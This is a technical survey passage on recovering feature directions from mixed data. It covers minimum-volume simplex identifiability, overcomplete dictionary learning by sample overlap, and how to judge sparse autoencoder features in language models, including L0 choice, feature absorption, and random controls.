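*Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) works out when the smallest simplex is the true one. It assumes noiseless pixels, non-negative weights that add up to one, and r linearly independent endmembers. Under these assumptions, the endmembers don't affect the answer, because going from weights to pixels multiplies the volume of every simplex by the same factor. It is therefore enough to study the weight vectors a = (a_1, …, a_r).

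The length of a weight vector measures its purity. It is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√r for an equal mixture of all r endmembers. Lin and colleagues use two measures for a whole dataset:

- The best purity ρ is the length of the longest weight vector in the data.
- The uniform purity γ is the largest radius R for which the convex hull of the data's weight vectors contains every possible weight vector of length up to R.

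If one endmember has a pure pixel and the others occur only in heavily mixed pixels, ρ is 1 but γ is low. If every endmember has a pure pixel, both are 1.

For three or more endmembers, ρ > 1/√(r − 1) is necessary for the smallest simplex to be unique and correct, and γ > 1/√(r − 1) is sufficient.

The same number appears in both conditions because of a ball inside the simplex. At the centre of a face, one weight is zero and the other r − 1 are equal, so the weight vector has length 1/√(r − 1). All weight vectors up to this length form a ball that just touches every face. If the data lie inside the ball, rotating the simplex around it doesn't change the volume or exclude any sample, so the data can't determine the orientation. If the hull of the data contains the ball and a little more towards every corner, any rotation of the simplex cuts off part of the hull. No simplex around the ball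 has a smaller volume than the true one, so the true one is the only simplex of minimum volume that contains the data.

Sparse mixtures easily meet the necessary condition. A sample with k equally strong components has a weight vector of length 1/√k, which is long enough whenever k is less than r − 1. The sufficient condition is harder to verify because computing γ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

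Lin and colleagues also tested the threshold on simulated scenes with 1,000 pixels, made from real spectra with 224 bands. They discarded weight vectors longer than a set limit and varied that limit. Recovery was exact when the limit was above 1/√(r − 1), but errors appeared below it.

### Pixels that mix two materials

Pixels that contain only two materials give a concrete example of the condition. Suppose that for every ordered pair of endmembers i and j, some pixel has a share α of i and 1 − α of j, with α above one half. The hull of these pixels is the set of mixtures in which no endmember has a share above α, which is the full simplex with its corners cut off.

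The cuts must leave the ball intact. At the ball's centre, endmember i has weight 1/r. The ball touches the opposite face, where this weight is 0, so on the other side it reaches a weight of 2/r. The smallest simplex is therefore correct if

α > 2/r.

With three endmembers, the dominant share must exceed 2/3. With four or more, 2/r is at most one half, so any majority is enough.

For example, take three endmembers and α = 0.6. The six pixels form a hexagon inside the true triangle. A second triangle, pointing the other way, also contains all six pixels but has only 64% of the true triangle's area. Its corners have weights such as (0.6, 0.6, −0.2), so each estimate is mostly a blend of two endmembers. At α = 0.8, the second triangle has almost twice the area of the true one, and the corners of the smallest triangle containing the pixels are exactly the three endmembers. On the same data, SPA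 would return pixels that are at most 80% pure.

With only two endmembers, the simplex is a line segment. The shortest segment containing the data ends at the two outermost pixels, so it gives the true endmembers only if both pixels are pure.

Covering every ordered pair of r endmembers takes r(r − 1) pixels, which is 12 for four endmembers and 999,000 for 1,000. If features fire independently and p is below one half, samples that contain exactly one given pair are rarer than pure samples of either feature. The result therefore helps when something prevents features from occurring alone, for example if every input contains exactly two, but not when pure samples are missing by chance. Lin and colleagues leave open whether mixtures of three or more endmembers could replace the pairs.

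### Limits of the smallest simplex

Finding the smallest simplex is NP-hard, so practical algorithms search for a good solution without a guarantee that it is the best. *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Chi and colleagues, 2015) avoids computing volumes by estimating each of the r faces from r − 1 pixels close to it, then calculating the corners from the faces. The result approaches the smallest simplex as the number of pixels grows.

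Noise is a more serious problem because it pushes samples outside the true simplex. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* notes that when data barely satisfy the noiseless condition, even tiny errors can produce a very different simplex. The paper proves a guarantee for data whose γ exceeds the threshold by some margin. The tolerated noise falls to zero as the margin does. It also contains a factor of 1/r^4.5, so doubling the number of endmembers divides it by about 23 if nothing else changes. The error bound grows with the square root of the noise level, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold.

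Many samples can average out noise, but the number required may be very large. *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes* (2025) proves that any method needs at least on the order of K³σ²/ε² samples to learn a K-dimensional simplex to accuracy ε at noise level σ. An existing polynomial-time algorithm requires at least on the order of K²² samples.

Activations also vary in total strength, so one must first restore the sum-to-one rule, which requires a pointed cone. The method requires linear independence too, which limits it to layers with no more features than dimensions. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) relaxes the independence requirement by looking for the faces of the hull that contain the most samples. For a triangle, its condition includes at least three samples on each side, as *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured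 Matrix Factorization* (2024) illustrates. The 2020 method can handle linearly dependent endmembers and many outliers, but a direction inside the hull of the others still isn't a corner.

### Samples that share a feature

Another approach doesn't use corners and works when features outnumber dimensions. If two samples h and h′ have strengths x and x′, their inner product is

h·h′ = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x′_j (w_i·w_j).

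Suppose the directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular. If two samples share no feature, every term in their inner product is small. If they share exactly one, that feature contributes x_i x′_i, which can stand out from the rest. The inner product can therefore reveal a shared feature before its direction is known.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, turn this into an algorithm:

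1. Connect every two samples whose inner product exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
2. Pick a connected pair and collect all samples connected to both.
3. Split the collected samples into pairs at random. Continue only if more than 61/64 of these pairs are also connected.
4. Find the direction along which the collected samples have the largest total squared projection, and record it as an estimate.
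5. Repeat for the other connected pairs, leaving out directions already found.

Step 3 checks that the original pair shares only one feature. If both samples contained features A and B, the collected samples would split into a group with A and a group with B, with few connections between them, and the check would fail. If the pair shares only A, nearly all of the collected samples contain A and are connected to one another. Their other features differ, so A's direction is the only one that nearly all of them share.

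*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) uses the same kind of graph but tests three samples at a time. If all three contain feature A, any new sample with A is likely to be connected to all of them. If the three have no common feature, a new sample connects to all of them only if it shares at least two different features with them, which is much rarer. Counting common neighbours distinguishes the two cases. A sample with k active features belongs to k of the resulting groups, one for each feature.

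### An example with 200 features and no pure samples

The following example can be checked by hand. It has 200 features in 100 dimensions. The first 100 directions are the coordinate axes, and the other 100 are the rows of a 100 × 100 Hadamard matrix divided by 10. These rows are perpendicular to one another, and their entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, so each has an inner product of ±0.1 with every axis. Each sample contains exactly two features at full strength, and each of the 19,900 possible pairs occurs once.

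Two samples with no common feature have an inner product between −0.4 and 0.4, because it is the sum of four terms, each at most 0.1 in absolute value. Two samples that share one feature have an inner product of at least 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 always separates the two cases.

The samples AB and AC share connections to 198 other samples. Of these, 197 contain A and are all connected to one another. The other is BC, which is connected to none of the 197. Any split of the 198 samples into 99 pairs therefore has at least 98 connected pairs, so the group passes the test.

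The average of the group is within 6° of w_A, because A occurs in almost every sample and each other feature occurs only once. The error comes from the other features, which all have positive strengths and so don't cancel. Subtracting half the mean of the whole dataset reduces the error to less than 0.1°. The factor is half because each sample in the group has one feature besides A, while samples in general have two.

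No two samples in this dataset point in the same direction, so clustering directions would find nothing. Fitting a single direction to each sample can also fail on such data. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2013) shows this for perpendicular directions and samples that contain two of them at equal strength, with random signs. Tilting one direction slightly towards another improves the fit to some samples that contain both. The fit to every other sample stays as good, because the sample's second feature can be used instead. The true directions are therefore not even a local optimum. Schnass proves that they are a local optimum if the strengths within each sample fall off enough for the strongest features to stand out.

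The groups in the example remain usable with less data and with noise. Keeping a random fifth of the samples would still leave about 40 in each group. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the 100 coordinates typically changes an inner product by only about 0.1.

### Conditions on sparsity, overlap and sample size

The proofs require incoherence: no two directions can have an inner product larger in absolute value than a constant (or at most a slowly growing factor) divided by √d. Random directions in high dimensions meet this condition, but the pentagon and antipodal pairs don't. The table lists the other main conditions for k active features per sample. It omits constants throughout and logarithmic factors in the number of samples.

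| Guarantee | Largest k | Number of samples | Average strength when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | d^(1/4) and n^(1/4) | n | zero |
| Arora and colleagues, main result | √d / log d and n^(2/5) | n²/k² + nk² | zero |
| Arora and colleagues, weaker assumptions | about d^(1/4) and n^(1/4) | the larger of n²/k² and nd^(3/2)/k² | any |

None of these sample sizes contains the factor e^λ that makes pure samples so expensive.

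The last column matters because feature strengths are never negative. If positive and negative strengths were equally likely, the k² interference terms in an inner product would mostly cancel, and their sum would grow like k/√d. Without that cancellation, the sum can reach k²/√d. With 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.01, the worst-case sum stays below one half only up to k = 7.

Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, suggest subtracting one sample from another. The feature strengths in the difference are symmetric around zero, but it has about twice as many active features as one sample.

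The proofs also require active features to have a minimum strength. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the product x_i x′_i exceeds one half only 15% of the time, so a threshold of one half misses most pairs that share a feature. A lower threshold admits more false connections.

More data doesn't remove all the error in the estimates of Agarwal and colleagues, because some of the error comes from features that overlap with the shared one. But rough directions are good enough to start a second stage, in which Arora and colleagues use them to estimate which features each sample contains, subtract all but one of those features and average what remains. If the first estimates are close enough and the data have no noise, each round of this reduces the error by a constant factor.

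The algorithm doesn't need pure samples, but for each feature it needs some pairs of samples that share that feature and no other. If feature B fires only when feature A does, any two samples that share B also share A, so the algorithm can't isolate B. Arora and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting how much more often features may fire together than they would by chance.

When samples have more than roughly √d active features, the inner product of two samples no longer reliably shows whether they share a feature. Novikov and White therefore compare one sample with the whole dataset. They weight every other sample by its inner product with the chosen one, then find the k directions in which the weighted samples vary most. These directions approximately span the space of the chosen sample's features. If two samples share one feature, their spaces intersect along that feature's direction.

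The guarantee allows k to grow almost in proportion to d, but the limit on k is d divided by more than the sixth power of log d. At d = 10,000, that power is about 610,000. Ignoring constants, the limit exceeds √d only above about 10²⁰ dimensions, so the theorem is of little use for networks of realistic size.

### Looking for features that are absent

The algorithm of Spielman and colleagues applies when there are exactly as many features as dimensions and the directions are linearly independent. It searches for the rows of the strength matrix X instead of the directions. Row i lists the strength of feature i in every sample, so it contains mostly zeros. A combination of two rows is non-zero wherever either feature is active, so it is less sparse. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest combinations of the rows of H.

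The algorithm looks for a vector v that is perpendicular to every direction except w_i. Then v·h = x_i (v·w_i), which is zero whenever feature i is absent. Suppose three features A, B and C in three dimensions always fire in pairs. The samples without A lie in the plane of w_B and w_C, and the samples without B lie in the plane of w_A and w_C. These planes meet along w_C, so we can recover that direction even though no sample is pure.

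Counting zeros directly leads to a hard optimization problem, so Spielman and colleagues minimize the sum of absolute values instead:

minimize |v·h_1| + … + |v·h_N|, subject to v·r = 1.

The constraint rules out v = 0. The vector r is the sum of two samples. If the samples have exactly one feature in common, that feature tends to have the largest strength in r, and the minimization tends to return its row. Shared features are therefore useful here too, although most of the method's information comes from absent features.

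They prove exact recovery when the average number of active features is between 2 and order √n, assuming symmetric strengths, no noise and on the order of n² log² n samples. Above order √(n log n) active features, the version that uses a single sample for r fails with high probability. In their simulations with 10 to 60 features and one to ten active at once, 5n ln n samples were usually enough. For 60 features, that is about 1,230 samples, compared with about 60,000 for n² ln² n. The best variant solved almost every case except those with ten features and six or more active.

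The assumption behind this method usually fails under superposition. When n is greater than d, the n − 1 directions other than a given feature's usually span the whole space. No non-zero v is then perpendicular to all of them, so the samples without that feature don't lie in a common plane.

### Choosing a method

If λ is low enough for every feature to appear alone several times, clustering directions is usually the simplest method, whether or not features outnumber dimensions. At higher λ, the choice of method depends on other properties of the data.

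| Data | Method | Assumption in place of purity |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ d, strengths sum to one, little noise | Smallest enclosing simplex | The mixtures spread far enough towards every corner |
| n = d, strengths don't sum to one, almost no noise, λ up to order √n | Sparse rows | Each feature is absent from most samples |
| n > d, nearly perpendicular directions, moderate noise, λ up to order d^(1/4), or √d with symmetric strengths | Groups of overlapping samples | Some samples share that feature and no other |
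| n > d, λ above order √d | Sparse autoencoder, without a useful guarantee | Few features are active in each sample |

If n is less than d and there is no noise, projecting the data onto the space they span reduces the problem to the case n = d.

In a trained network, n is unknown, but the data give some indication of whether it exceeds d. If n is at most d and the directions are linearly independent, the samples without a given feature lie in a subspace of at most d − 1 dimensions. If the feature is rare, this subspace contains most of the samples. If a careful search finds no such subspace and the noise is small, there are probably more features than dimensions.

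With superposition, the limits on λ are low at the widths of real networks. For a layer with 768 dimensions, √d is about 28 and d^(1/4) is about 5, before any constants. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, which exceeds both. Methods can work where no theorem guarantees it, as one type of sparse autoencoder did on the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, but then one has to check each result separately.

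## Judging a result from a trained network

With a trained network, one has to judge both λ and the recovered directions from indirect evidence.

### How many features are active at once

Most estimates of λ for language models come from sparse autoencoders. Researchers report L0, the average number of latents active per token (a word or part of a word). If every latent stood for exactly one of the network's features, L0 would equal λ.

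*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's Qwen language models, with L0 set to 50 or 100. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists three target L0 ranges between 10 and 150 for autoencoders trained on one of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its method with existing TopK autoencoders for the older Gemma-2-2B, which keep between 40 and 640 latents per token. If features fired independently, a feature would be alone in a fraction e^(−λ) of its appearances, which gives the following odds.

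| Autoencoders | L0 | Appearances in which a feature is alone |
|---|---|---|
| *gemma scope 2 4b it*, small | 10–20 | 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 500 million |
| *gemma scope 2 4b it*, medium | 30–60 | 1 in 10¹³ to 1 in 10²⁶ |
| *gemma scope 2 4b it*, large | 60–150 | 1 in 10²⁶ to 1 in 10⁶⁵ |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 50 or 100 | 2 in 10²² or 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
| TopK series in *Shaped SAEs* | 40–640 | 4 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 10²⁷⁸ |

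Pure samples might be found only in the first row. With 16,384 latents and 10 active per token, an average latent fires on one token in 1,600, so an average feature would appear alone about once in 36 million tokens. One could record that many tokens, but the same model also has autoencoders with an L0 of 60 or more, which imply that no pure samples will ever turn up.

Much of this spread comes from the analyst's choice of k in a TopK autoencoder, or of the sparsity penalty's weight in other types. Allowing more latents to be active usually improves the reconstruction, with no obvious place to stop. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates two released autoencoders of equal width for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, labelled 36 and 70 after their L0. They leave 23% and 19% of the variance unexplained, and neither figure is enough to determine the right L0.

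L0 has two further problems as a measure of purity. A TopK autoencoder with k = 50 activates about 50 latents on every token, so L0 would be about 50 even on a pure sample. L0 also counts faint and strong latents equally, although a token with one dominant feature and 49 faint ones might be nearly pure. One can look for such tokens by comparing the largest latent on each token with the sum of the others, preferably in an autoencoder that lets the number of active latents vary.

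### Features that exclude or require one another

The odds in the table assume that features fire independently, but real features do not. Some exclude each other, such as "this passage is in French" and "this passage is in German". Exclusion can make pure samples much more common. With 100 features at p = 0.01, the pure share rises from 58% under independence to 100% if only one feature can fire at a time.

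Exclusion helps less when it works only within small groups. Suppose 100 groups each contribute one active feature on half of all inputs, so λ is again 50. An active feature is alone if the other 99 groups are inactive. The probability of this is 0.5⁹⁹, or about 2 in 10³⁰, which is 100 million times lower than under independence. Exclusion within groups makes the number of active features vary less around its average, so a count as low as one becomes even less likely. With many groups of this kind, exclusion raises purity only if λ is below about 2.

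How often a particular feature appears alone depends on the average number of other features active when it is present. If this average is 3 instead of 50, and the other features fire independently, the feature is alone in about 5% of its appearances. A feature for long strings of digits might be like this, since many grammar and topic features would be inactive there. A few features could therefore have plenty of pure samples in a network where most have none.

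Hierarchy has the opposite effect, because a feature (the child) that fires only with a broader one (the parent) never appears alone. If the ratio of their strengths is fixed, the child's samples lie along a ray whose direction is a weighted sum of the two features' directions. With equal strengths and perpendicular directions of equal length, this ray is 45° from the child's direction, or 55° if the parent in turn requires a grandparent. If the ratio varies, the samples fill the wedge between the two directions and form no single ray for the child.

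Subtracting the average activation of samples with only the parent from the average of samples with both features gives the child's direction, if the parent is equally strong in both groups and nothing else differs. Sorting samples into these groups requires labels or an earlier estimate of the parent.

### Correlated features and the wrong L0

Features that merely tend to fire together can also cause an autoencoder to learn the wrong features, even when pure samples are common. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active with probability 0.4, so λ is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. There is no superposition, and if the features were independent, 28% of the non-zero samples would be pure.

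The autoencoders used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch, so L0, the average number kept per sample, need not be a whole number. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions exactly. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct directions even though it started from them. The latents for the other four features took on a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. Without correlation, no mixing occurred. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

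A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with feature probabilities from 0.345 down to 0.05, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with the correct L0 again learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Yet the autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true directions and the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

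Starting training with L0 too low also left many latents wrong, even after L0 rose from 2 to 11, whereas the autoencoder still found the correct features when L0 began at 20 and fell to 11.

*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that the true directions are not even a local optimum when some samples contain more active features than the autoencoder may use. Suppose features i and j are both active, but only latent i is allowed to fire. Tilt its direction slightly towards w_j, so that it is proportional to w_i + εw_j. For perpendicular directions of length 1, the error on this sample becomes

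(x_j − εx_i)² / (1 + ε²).

For small ε, this falls by about 2εx_i x_j. On all other samples, the error rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error.

The proof explains only part of the experiment. It covers autoencoders without offsets, for which the favoured tilt is always towards the missing feature, even if the two features are independent. The trained autoencoders did not tilt when the features were uncorrelated, and tilted in the opposite direction when the correlation was negative. They had offsets, which can supply the missing feature's average contribution, so a tilt probably helps only when the features are correlated.

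### Choosing L0 from the directions

One can detect mixing without knowing the true features. If latents i and j contain shares γ_i and γ_j of the same third feature, and their main features are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γ_i γ_j instead of zero. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents and looks for the L0 that minimizes this average. In the 50-feature test, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11.

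For language models, the same method gives a λ higher than the L0 of most public autoencoders in the paper's survey, which is below 100. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, autoencoders with 32,768 latents showed a sharp rise in similarity when L0 fell below about 200. They also scored best at an L0 of about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few latents predict labelled properties of text. At λ = 200, an independent feature would be alone once in 10⁸⁷ appearances.

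The figure of 200 is rough. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. The result also depends on the autoencoder's width. When the 50-feature data went into an autoencoder with only 25 latents, the minimum moved from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. If Gemma-2-2B has many more than 32,768 features, its true λ could be well above 200.

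### Feature absorption

In sparse autoencoders trained on language models, a latent that seems to represent one concept sometimes fails to activate on inputs where the concept is clearly present, because a more specific latent activates instead. Bal describes this effect, called feature absorption, as a result of training for sparsity on features that form a hierarchy. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity doesn't remove it.

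A small example shows why training favours latents that mix features. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at full strength, and feature 2 never occurs alone. If only one latent may fire, an autoencoder with the true directions misses one of the features whenever both are present, for an expected error of 0.4. *Sparse but Wrong* uses these numbers to show that tilting latent 1 towards feature 2 lowers the error to 0.154. Two latents along w_1 and w_1 + w_2 lower it to zero, because each input then needs at most one latent.

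The latent for w_1 + w_2 points along the apparent ray of the child, so an autoencoder and a search for pure samples would give the same wrong direction. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a single feature. Absorption also makes L0 underestimate λ, because one latent stands for two active features. A token on which only one latent fires may still contain both a broad feature and a narrower one.

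### Archetypal autoencoders

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies a corner-based method to trained networks. It builds on archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that describes each data point as a weighted average of extreme points. The paper requires every direction in a sparse autoencoder to be a weighted average of activations, which keeps it inside the data's convex hull. Finding the hull's true corners was infeasible, so each direction is a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version allows small departures from the hull of these centres.

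Their main result is that the relaxed version learns more consistent directions across training runs than a TopK autoencoder. They trained each autoencoder several times on DINOv2 with 2,000 directions, matched the directions between runs and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK, although both explained about 89% of the variance. They also compared the directions with those that a network's final layer uses to recognise each class of image. For a vision transformer with 32,000 directions, the average similarity to the nearest match was 0.50 for the relaxed version and 0.29 for TopK.

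In another test, Fel and colleagues assembled images from four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some latent could detect each object. The relaxed version was right 94–96% of the time and TopK 81–83%. With a set of 20, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so TopK may have learned less than its score suggests.

None of these experiments tests purity. Every image in the last one contained four objects, so it measured detection within mixtures. The hull constraint doesn't select pure directions either, because a convex hull contains all the mixtures in the data and their averages, such as cluster centres.

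Even the stability result has a simpler explanation. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the archetypal runs all started from the same cluster centres, so their directions were identical before training began. They repeated the comparison on Pythia-160m with independent random starts and measured one minus the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the average was about 0.35 for the archetypal version and 0.17 for TopK, so the archetypal runs agreed less. When they kept the shared start but removed the hull constraint, two runs agreed more closely than they had with the constraint.

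Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, apply archetypal analysis directly to each layer of convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that the extreme points, or archetypes, are robust and do not depend on the dataset, and they use weighted averages of these points to explain individual decisions. These results are evidence that the archetypes are stable and interpretable, but they do not show whether an archetype contains a single feature, because strong mixtures can also be corners of the data and would be just as stable.

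### Semi-nonnegative factorisation

In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) come closer to the form H = WX. They study MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They require the strengths in X to be non-negative but allow entries of either sign in W. Each column of W is a feature, and they keep only its largest entries so that it involves few neurons.

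Shafran and colleagues fitted between 100 and 400 features to layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each feature from the inputs that activated the feature most strongly, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The researchers also added each feature to the model's activations while it wrote text. As rated by a language model, this steered the text towards the concept better than autoencoder features did. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of fitting ones.

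These results concern interpretability and causal effect. One could also start to measure purity from the matrix X by counting the samples in which one strength dominates. But with only 100 features fitted to a layer with thousands of neurons, each fitted feature may combine many of the network's own features, so a sample that looks pure in X may not be pure in the network.

In their analysis of weekdays, for example, the features for Monday to Sunday shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Wednesday raised the score for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the other six by 2.7 to 4.3. A ray for Wednesday would therefore probably be the sum of a general weekday direction and one specific to Wednesday.

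### Samples on one ray

The true feature directions in a trained network are unknown, so a claimed direction needs other checks, starting with the samples used to estimate it. Pure samples of one feature should differ only in scale once the offset is subtracted. Lying close together isn't enough, because an algorithm that collects everything within 10° of a centre always returns samples within 10° of it, whether or not they are pure.

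The arrangement inside the cluster is more informative. In high dimensions, nearly all of a cluster's volume is close to its edge, so most evenly spread mixtures would lie there. The angles of pure samples from the centre should instead peak at a value that depends on the noise, and stronger samples should lie closer to the centre. Comparing the average directions of the stronger and weaker halves can also reveal a leftover offset, which would tilt the weaker half more. This comparison is impossible if all the samples have about the same strength, because they then lie around a single point rather than along a ray.

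Some perfect clusters do not come from features. In a language model that reads from left to right, identical text up to a token produces identical activations at that token, so one should remove repeated passages first. Special tokens and unusually long activations also need care, particularly with SPA, because it picks the longest vector first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Gemma Scope excludes start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations of large norm without specifying the exact threshold.

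Two features that always fire in a fixed ratio will pass every version of this check.

### Repeated and planted directions

A real direction should reappear in separate data. One can test this by splitting the documents into two halves, running the whole method on each, and matching the resulting directions one to one by signed cosine similarity. The split should be by document, not by token, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. The two runs also need independent random starts, as the archetypal results show.

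Some true directions will fail this check by chance. If a feature has an average of eight pure samples in each half and the minimum cluster size is five, the method finds it in both halves about 81% of the time. A wrong direction can also pass the check. In *Sparse but Wrong*, correlations in the data determined the mixing, so two halves of the same dataset would produce the same mistake.

Planted directions test whether the method could have found a feature. One picks random directions and adds them to recorded activations at known strengths and frequencies. In a network with λ near 50, other features will almost always be active alongside a planted direction, so the test also needs artificial pure samples that consist of the offset, the planted direction and realistic noise. If the method finds planted directions only in these pure samples, its failure to find some other feature is weak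 evidence that the feature is absent. Planting a parent and a child shows whether the method returns their sum.

Researchers can also plant structure in the inputs, as Fel and colleagues did with their assembled images, or in a separate model. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) first trained a small transformer on sequences from five independent sources with known geometry. The method recovered all five without supervision, with an average R² of 0.61 on new data (1 is a perfect fit).

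### Random controls

Levinson then searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of latents whose combined output fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex. Thirteen groups passed the geometric screening, but so did three groups of randomly chosen latents. The shape alone was therefore not sufficient evidence, so Levinson also tested whether a sample's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the thirteen real groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random groups did.

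Three controls are too few to be conclusive. If the five passes had been assigned at random among the sixteen groups, all five would have gone to real groups 29% of the time. A hundred controls with no passes would be much stronger evidence, since they would put an upper bound of about 3% on the false-pass rate.

For a search based on clustering, a suitable control is random data with the same mean, covariance and distribution of lengths as the activations but without any rays. The search should find no clusters in this data. If it finds 20 there and 100 in the activations, about a fifth of the 100 are probably false. Measures of interpretability also need a control. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

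Another control tests purity specifically. It subtracts the offset and replaces each activation with the sum of ten random ones. The feature directions stay the same, but λ becomes ten times as large. If λ was 1, the share of inputs with exactly one active feature falls from 37% to 0.05%. A method that still finds the same directions must be getting them from mixtures. The sums also contain about three times as much noise, so they should be compared with original data that has had noise added to match.

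### Intervening on a direction

A direction could pass all of these checks even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses it, one changes the activation along that direction and observes the output. One should predict the effect beforehand, because almost any large change to an activation will have some effect that one can interpret afterwards.

Bal shows that a latent can match a feature geometrically even when removing the latent's contribution has no effect. This happened for 17 of 22 matched features in a poorly trained autoencoder, because the latent never fired when the feature was present. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, Bal found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and removal had no effect for one of the seven.

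Adding a direction and removing it can give different answers. In Bal's toy model, five antipodal pairs contained features whose latents never fired. Removing those latents changed nothing, but adding their directions steered the output precisely. One should therefore try both and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length. This comparison is needed because in Levinson's steering test, one of the three random groups scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real groups that qualified for the test.

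An intervention can also reveal that a direction is a sum of features. If a supposed Monday direction raises the scores of all seven days, it probably includes a general day-of-the-week component. One can subtract an estimate of that component and test whether the remainder still raises the score of "Monday" without raising those of the other days.
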